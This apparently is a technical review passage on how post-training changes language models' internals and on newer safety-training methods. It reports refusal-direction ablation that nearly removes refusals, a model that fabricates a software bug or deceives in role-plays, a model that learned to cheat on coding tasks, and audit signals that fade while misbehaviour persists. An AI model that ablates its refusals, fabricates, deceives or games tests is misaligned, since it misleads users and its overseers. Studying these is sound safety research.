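Du and colleagues tested whether post-training moves factual knowledge to other parts of the network. They paired true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched internal states from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one layer and position at a time, and measured how strongly the model then favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". This showed at which layers and positions the relevant information affects the answer.

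For Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned versions, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.979 on all seven datasets. One dataset contained facts from the SFT data, so the result is not limited to facts absent from post-training. The correlations somewhat overstate the agreement because the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero. Individual points differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the parts of the statement that mattered were mainly the subject, the object and the last token both before and after post-training.

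Post-training barely changes the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the base model's direction also works in the tuned models. On six datasets, a probe trained on the base model classified the tuned models' states about as accurately as a probe trained on those models, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to a tuned model's states also changed its answers about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction. All six datasets contain only affirmative statements, which may be why the representation of truth looks more stable here than in Laubrock's results on negated statements.

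In sycophantic agreement, a model gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Part of the model's computation persists and part changes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* separates the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by patching individual attention heads, the units in an attention layer that move information between positions. The experiments used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. The user's opinion began to affect the state at the last token around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer in layers 17 and later.

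A few early heads carried much of the information about the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of these heads with their outputs on the same question without the opinion reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. These heads seem to pass on a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. When their output was copied into an unrelated question, it promoted the suggested answer only about a fifth as much as the output of the later retrieval heads did.

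The experimenters then compared the heads in the base and tuned models. The effect in the table is the share of the original answer's lead that patching one head restores, averaged over ten heads. The slope relates effects in the tuned model to those in the base model across all heads in that group, so a slope of 1 means no overall change.

| | Effect, base | Effect, tuned | Slope | Heads in the top ten of both |
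|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later heads (answer retrieval) | 0.117 | 0.118 | 1.01 | 9 |
| Early heads (user's opinion) | 0.051 | 0.116 | 1.33 | 7 |

The base model already had both mechanisms, and post-training mainly strengthened the one that carries the opinion. The apparent doubling probably overstates the increase, because the ten early heads were the ones with the strongest effects in the tuned model. The slope of 1.33 across all the early heads suggests a smaller increase. The researchers compared base and tuned versions only for Llama, so it is unknown whether post-training has the same effect in the Mistral and Gemma models they also studied.

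### Refusal directions change, and confidence remains unexplained

The refusal direction is less stable across post-training. Du and colleagues calculated this direction in each of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B as the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had little similarity to those of the two tuned versions. They then tested all three directions in the final tuned model, removing each one on harmful requests and adding it on harmless ones.

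| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Final tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction barely affected refusal in the tuned model. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training strengthens the writing of refusals, but the method may also have failed to find a good refusal direction in the base model. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its average states may reflect harmful content more than refusal. Removing the direction from the base model itself lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. Kissane and colleagues found that directions from tuned models do control refusal in base models, so base models can respond to a signal that this method fails to extract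 from them.

Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons" cause the changes in confidence. These neurons, in the last feed-forward network, have large output weights but little effect on the order of the tokens. Through the final normalization, they can scale all the logits up or down together, much as temperature does. Base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar output weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared only the neurons' weights, not their activations, and an unchanged neuron can have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more strongly. He and Cao instead link changes in confidence to the near-uniform scaling of weights, which would spread the cause over the whole network.

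### Features specific to the tuned model

The comparisons above test concepts that researchers chose in advance. A crosscoder instead searches for differences by learning a shared dictionary of features for two models. For each text x, it calculates how active each feature j is, fⱼ(x), and reconstructs both models' states at one layer from the same activities:

h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base + b_base

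h_tuned(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_tuned + b_tuned

Each feature has a separate vector d in each model, and b is a constant. Training allows only a few features to be active at once. If a feature's vector has length 2 in the tuned model and 0 in the base model, the feature appears to be new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such features are not new. The original method penalizes the length of every vector. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, this penalty can shrink the base model's vector for it to zero, although the concept is still there. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept in the base model through a combination of other features. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the original method found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most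 failed a check for these errors. A version that keeps the most active features instead of penalizing length largely avoided the problem.

The features that passed were active on several kinds of harmful request, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on chat template tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested whether these differences affect the output by putting base states from layer 13, the middle of the network, into the upper layers of the chat model and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding the contributions of all the chat model's features removed 59% of this divergence over whole answers and 78% over nine tokens near the start. So the middle layers already contain differences that affect what the model writes. However, the part of the activations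 that the crosscoder did not reconstruct carried at least as much information about whole answers as its features did.

This evidence comes from one layer of a small model. The method also can't distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different text, so a feature that passes the checks may not be a new representation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that reserving a separate set of dictionary features for each model isolates model-specific features better, and extends the comparison to models with different architectures.

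### The Assistant's character comes partly from pretraining

Post-training teaches a model to answer as a particular character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this character is new. The researchers asked tuned models to answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the models' internal states over the answers to get vectors for each role. The Assistant axis is the model's average state when it answers as itself minus the average over the other roles. It closely matched the main direction along which the roles differed, with consultants and analysts near the Assistant and ghosts and bards far from it.

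For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers gave the base model the tuned model's role-play answers and repeated the analysis. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. Anthropic reports that the Assistant axes of base and tuned models also looked very similar. Because both models read the same answers, some of the similarity may reflect how they process the text rather than a shared representation of character.

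Steering is stronger evidence because it shows what the axis does in a base model. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two tuned models, added it to the states of their base models, and had the base models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and away from religious or spiritual roles. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on human characters that the base model already represents, and to gain associations such as being an AI later. They tested only two pairs of models, so it is unclear how general this is.

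### Assistant reactions appear before the answer

Post-training can change where a model represents the Assistant's reactions, even if the model inherits much of the Assistant character from its base model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to a tuned Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. At the word "is", the tuned model's top lens tokens included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. The base model's top tokens were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

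Similarly, when users mentioned a death while asking for practical help, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the tuned model than in the base model during the user's message. Both models gave similar answers, but the base model tended to represent these reactions only after its answer had begun. One possible reason is that a base model has to predict the user's next word, while post-training rewards only the assistant's response, so the tuned model can use its internal states at the user's words to prepare that response.

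The researchers wrote only nine prompts about bereavement, all meant to provoke this reaction. Even if all nine had shown the difference, it could still be absent from up to about a third of similar prompts (95% confidence interval). All these comparisons also come from a single pair of proprietary models, so they show that post-training can have this effect, not that it usually does.

Other tests found signs that the tuned model registers departures from its usual behaviour. When it played one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but they never did in the base model. In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial for both models. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials in the tuned model and 17% in the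 base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. The researchers did not show that the failure to suppress the concept caused these words, so they may be a response to the instruction itself.

The clearest gap between internal state and output came from forced choices. The researchers asked the tuned model to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it disfavoured. Immediately after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more than in the base model given the same text. Yet the tuned model went on to argue for the disfavoured option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. "BUT" was much weaker when the reply began with the model's preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that clearly didn't suit a person described in the prompt. The model argued for the factual errors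 and unsuitable choices only 3% of the time.

When the model leaves "BUT" unspoken, its output diverts from an objection that post-training introduced. The objection has internal support in the tuned model but little in the base model, so the output departs from a preference the tuned model shows when it can choose freely, rather than from an answer preserved from pretraining. It is less clear why the model doesn't output "BUT". The forced opening may be enough to prevent it. Part of the lens signal could also anticipate a concession later in the argument. Showing that the objection has causal support would require changing that signal and checking whether the model then objects.

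## Training methods that reach beyond the opening words of an answer

Ordinary refusal training changes the first few tokens of an answer far more than the later ones. Newer methods try to control how much training changes the starting model, and at which tokens. Some reward the written reasoning or the content of the whole answer, some limit the change to what refusing requires, and one trains only on text that never appears in normal use. For all the open models in these studies, the starting model had already been through post-training and was not a base model.

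### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can reveal harmful details in it even when the final answer is a refusal. To prevent this, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four rewards in *SAVeR²* to train models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For harmful requests, a second language model grades whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers constructive advice.

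The method also tries to protect ordinary abilities. Each step computes a gradient g_s for safety and a gradient g_r for problems in mathematics, code and other subjects. If their inner product is negative, the safety update would make the model worse at those problems, so the method removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

With g_s = (−1, 2) and g_r = (1, 0), the inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). This guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only a score on the sampled problems, not the model's internal states.

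Sun and colleagues plotted the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model at each token position. The divergence stayed high throughout answers on safety data and low on general data. They infer that training changed the model's reasoning deeply and preserved its other abilities, but the curves show neither directly. A short round of SFT had first taught the models a format in which they assess a request, identify its intent, justify a refusal, refuse and redirect, so some of the late divergence may reflect that format. The average divergence on general data can also be low even if training changed a few tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

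Benchmarks provide better evidence. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score for safe answers rose from 71.8% to 98.9%, and its score for safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%. Four other training methods that used a single safety signal scored 96% to 99% for answers but only 27% to 46% for reasoning. Grading the reasoning separately therefore changed text that training with a single signal left mostly unsafe.

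The method lowered the model's score on one coding test from 39.8 to 33.7, although its average over five general benchmarks barely changed, from 65.5 to 64.8. The claim that the method eliminates the harm to reasoning is therefore too strong. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training data limited the rise to 22.3%.

### Moving the decision into an assessment

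Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the opening words of an answer largely determine the rest, and they have the model state its decision there. A system prompt tells the model to write one line about the user's intent, then a line with the label COMPLY or REFUSE, then its reply. In one version of the training, the model earns a reward if it chooses the right label for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless and then writes a reply. The table shows that version's results on conversations where a harmful request develops over several turns, and on a standard set of harmless requests.

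| Model | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, starting model | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| With the new prompt only | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| With the prompt and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| With the new prompt only | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| With the prompt and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Both trained models refused more than half of a harder set of harmless requests. Scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed, but those tests bypass the chat template and therefore the assessment. They show that training preserved these abilities, but they don't measure how well the model performs when it has to assess each request first.

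Ma and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models, giving both the new prompt. They report that the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, and they infer that training moved the safety decision into the assessment. However, they measured the divergence on answers that the untrained model had written without the new prompt, which contain neither an assessment nor a decision. They used other outputs to mark where the decision usually falls. The measurements therefore show how divergence varies with distance from the start of an answer, not how it varies during an actual assessment.

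Their interventions are more convincing. When they replaced the assessment and decision with fixed text ending in REFUSE, even the untrained models replied safely in every case. With text ending in COMPLY, the untrained models became far less safe, while the trained models remained much safer. The written decision therefore affects the reply, and training also changed how the models reply after a given decision. In a separate experiment, leaving out the decision line reduced safety far more than leaving out the assessment, so the decision seems to matter more than the reasoning meant to justify it.

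This approach moves the decision point but does not make safe behaviour deep. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the protection as shallow by construction. Training added substantial protection after the decision point in Llama, but only marginal protection in Qwen3.

### Self-distillation on the model's own answers

A different aim is to change only what safety requires. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, train a model to match a frozen copy of itself that receives an extra instruction. For harmful requests, the instruction tells the copy (the teacher) to refuse. For harmless ones, it tells the teacher to help. The model being trained (the student) writes an answer without the instruction, and the loss compares the two models' predictions at every token of that answer:

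L = E[Σₜ KL(π_teacher(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

Here c is the instruction, x the request and y the student's answer. The main experiments average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction. "On-policy" means the student generates the training text as it learns.

For the divergence in the formula, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If both give the next word a probability of 0.6, the gradient on its logit is zero. SFT on the same word would have a gradient of −0.4 and keep raising its probability, although the models already agree. If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the gradient is 0.48, which lowers the logit of "Sure". Training therefore changes the student mainly where the instruction changes the prediction.

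The table averages results over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT version used requests from the same source, and it used safe answers that each model had written in advance.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SFT on self-written answers | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

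On average, self-distillation did better than SFT on all three measures and almost preserved the reasoning score. But the smallest model's reasoning score still fell from 51.7 to 48.0, and one model refused more harmless requests after self-distillation than after SFT.

To explain the result, Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between the teacher and the starting model at each token of 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about 30. It was especially high on openings such as "Here" and "Sure" and on formatting marks. After self-distillation, the student was closer to the teacher than the SFT model was.

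This analysis shows where the teacher disagrees with the starting model, but it doesn't measure how far either training method moved the model. The claim that self-distillation concentrates its changes on early tokens is therefore an inference. The self-distillation loss also rewards being closer to the teacher, so the finding that the self-distilled model is closer mainly confirms that the training worked.

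Li and colleagues restrict the change further in SafeSteer, whose loss covers only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. Their teacher is the starting model with a refusal direction added to its states, and they train on 100 harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average general-ability score stayed at about 69. In Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Extending the loss to the whole vocabulary lowered mathematics and coding scores by 0.4 to 3.9 points across four models.

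They also compared the last-layer states of the trained and starting models on 300 general prompts, found that the states overlapped almost completely, and concluded that the safety changes are separate from general abilities. But they made the comparison in a two-dimensional projection that also included the teacher, whose large shift could hide smaller ones. General prompts also can't show what changed on harmful requests, which the training targeted.

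Both methods depend on the starting model already being able to refuse. Fu and colleagues measured how often an instruction turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones, and found rates from 9% to 78% across three instructions and three models. Within each model, instructions with higher rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. These methods make a behaviour the model already has its default, so they may work poorly on a model that can't refuse well when told to.

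### Rewarding what an answer contains

Fu and colleagues also instructed the teacher not to offer a safer or educational version of the answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the opposite approach. Its SFT stage teaches the model to reason about safety policies, and its reinforcement learning stage penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and rewards both direct and indirect help. The aim is for the model to help as far as it safely can, instead of first deciding whether to refuse the whole request.

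Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus twice the severity of any harm. A detailed procedure with helpfulness 1.0 and severity 0.8 earns −0.6, a bare refusal earns 0, and general safety guidance with helpfulness 0.6 and no harm earns 0.6. If only refusals were rewarded, the guidance would count as a failure.

Such a reward should also affect later tokens, because an answer that goes on to give safe guidance scores higher than one that stops after refusing. Diversion may then occur anywhere in the text. For example, a safe completion could begin exactly as a full answer would but omit one quantity in its third paragraph, and comparing only the opening tokens would not reveal the omission.

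OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, that its mistakes were less severe, and that it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, so OpenAI's controlled experiments are better evidence for the method itself. All of these comparisons are of outputs, so they don't show whether the omitted details remain in the model's states.

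Later methods combine refusal with useful content. SAVeR² includes a reward for constructive advice after a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and alternatives to the refusal by changing the model's activations as it answers, without further training.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Counterfactual reflection training is meant to change a model's behaviour without showing the model examples of that behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers took 10,000 tasks, let Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut it off at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and a reflection for the model to imitate. The same model had written the reflections using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers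 removed the principles before training and computed the loss only on the reflection.

Training on the reflection can affect uninterrupted answers because the reflection depends, through attention, on the model's states at earlier positions. The gradient passes back through those states to the weights that produced them. In similar situations later, the changed weights produce different states even if nobody asks for a reflection.

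The researchers tested the model without any reflection question. In 27 long transcripts, the model had to summarize the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. In 100 role-plays, a hidden instruction told the model to mislead the user. Scores run from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception. The Jacobian lens showed that words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the trained model's states before it answered. The researchers therefore also deleted the directions for those words.

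| | Fabricated bug | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Starting model, directions deleted | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reflection-trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Reflection-trained model, directions deleted | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, the deletion reduced the gap between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, which is good evidence that the new states caused most of the improvement. On the role-plays, it raised the trained model's score by 0.18 and the starting model's by 0.10, so the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement there must have another cause. Deleting an equal number of other directions that training had strengthened would show whether the ethical content of these directions matters. The two tests cover only honesty in one model, so they don't measure any loss of general ability.

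This experiment links a change in internal states to a change in behaviour, which the KL curves do not. The model's states were already different before it began to answer, so the training did not simply divert output from an unchanged internal judgment.

### Consistent behaviour and visible internal signals

Training that changes later parts of an answer, or the internal states that produce it, may make safe behaviour more consistent, but it may also remove useful knowledge. The ability tests in these studies mostly cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so they could miss the loss of legitimately useful knowledge close to refused topics, such as some chemistry. Refusal rates can't detect this loss either, because a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it may refuse in the same words.

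Narrow methods probably leave more of the withheld answer in place. In self-distillation, the teacher has the starting model's weights and refuses only because of an instruction or an added direction, so the student can learn to match it without losing any knowledge. Laubrock's experiments showed that labelled examples can redirect a judgment while barely changing how the model represents the texts. An auditor might therefore still find the withheld answer with a probe or lens, but the answer might also return if later training weakened the refusal. High KL divergence late in an answer is not evidence that training erased the withheld information.

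Safety training can also weaken the signals that auditors use. The researchers who developed reflection training examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer. Later safety training made these words less prominent, although the model still misbehaved on some longer coding tasks. If such a signal fades faster than the behaviour, an audit based on it will overstate the model's safety.

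Reflection training raises a related problem because it strengthens words that an auditor might take as signs of honesty. Behaviour improved along with those words in the two tests, but the words could become more prominent in another situation without the same improvement, so auditors would need to test behaviour separately. They could also probe for the withheld information before and after training to compare how much of it narrow and deep methods remove at the same refusal rate.
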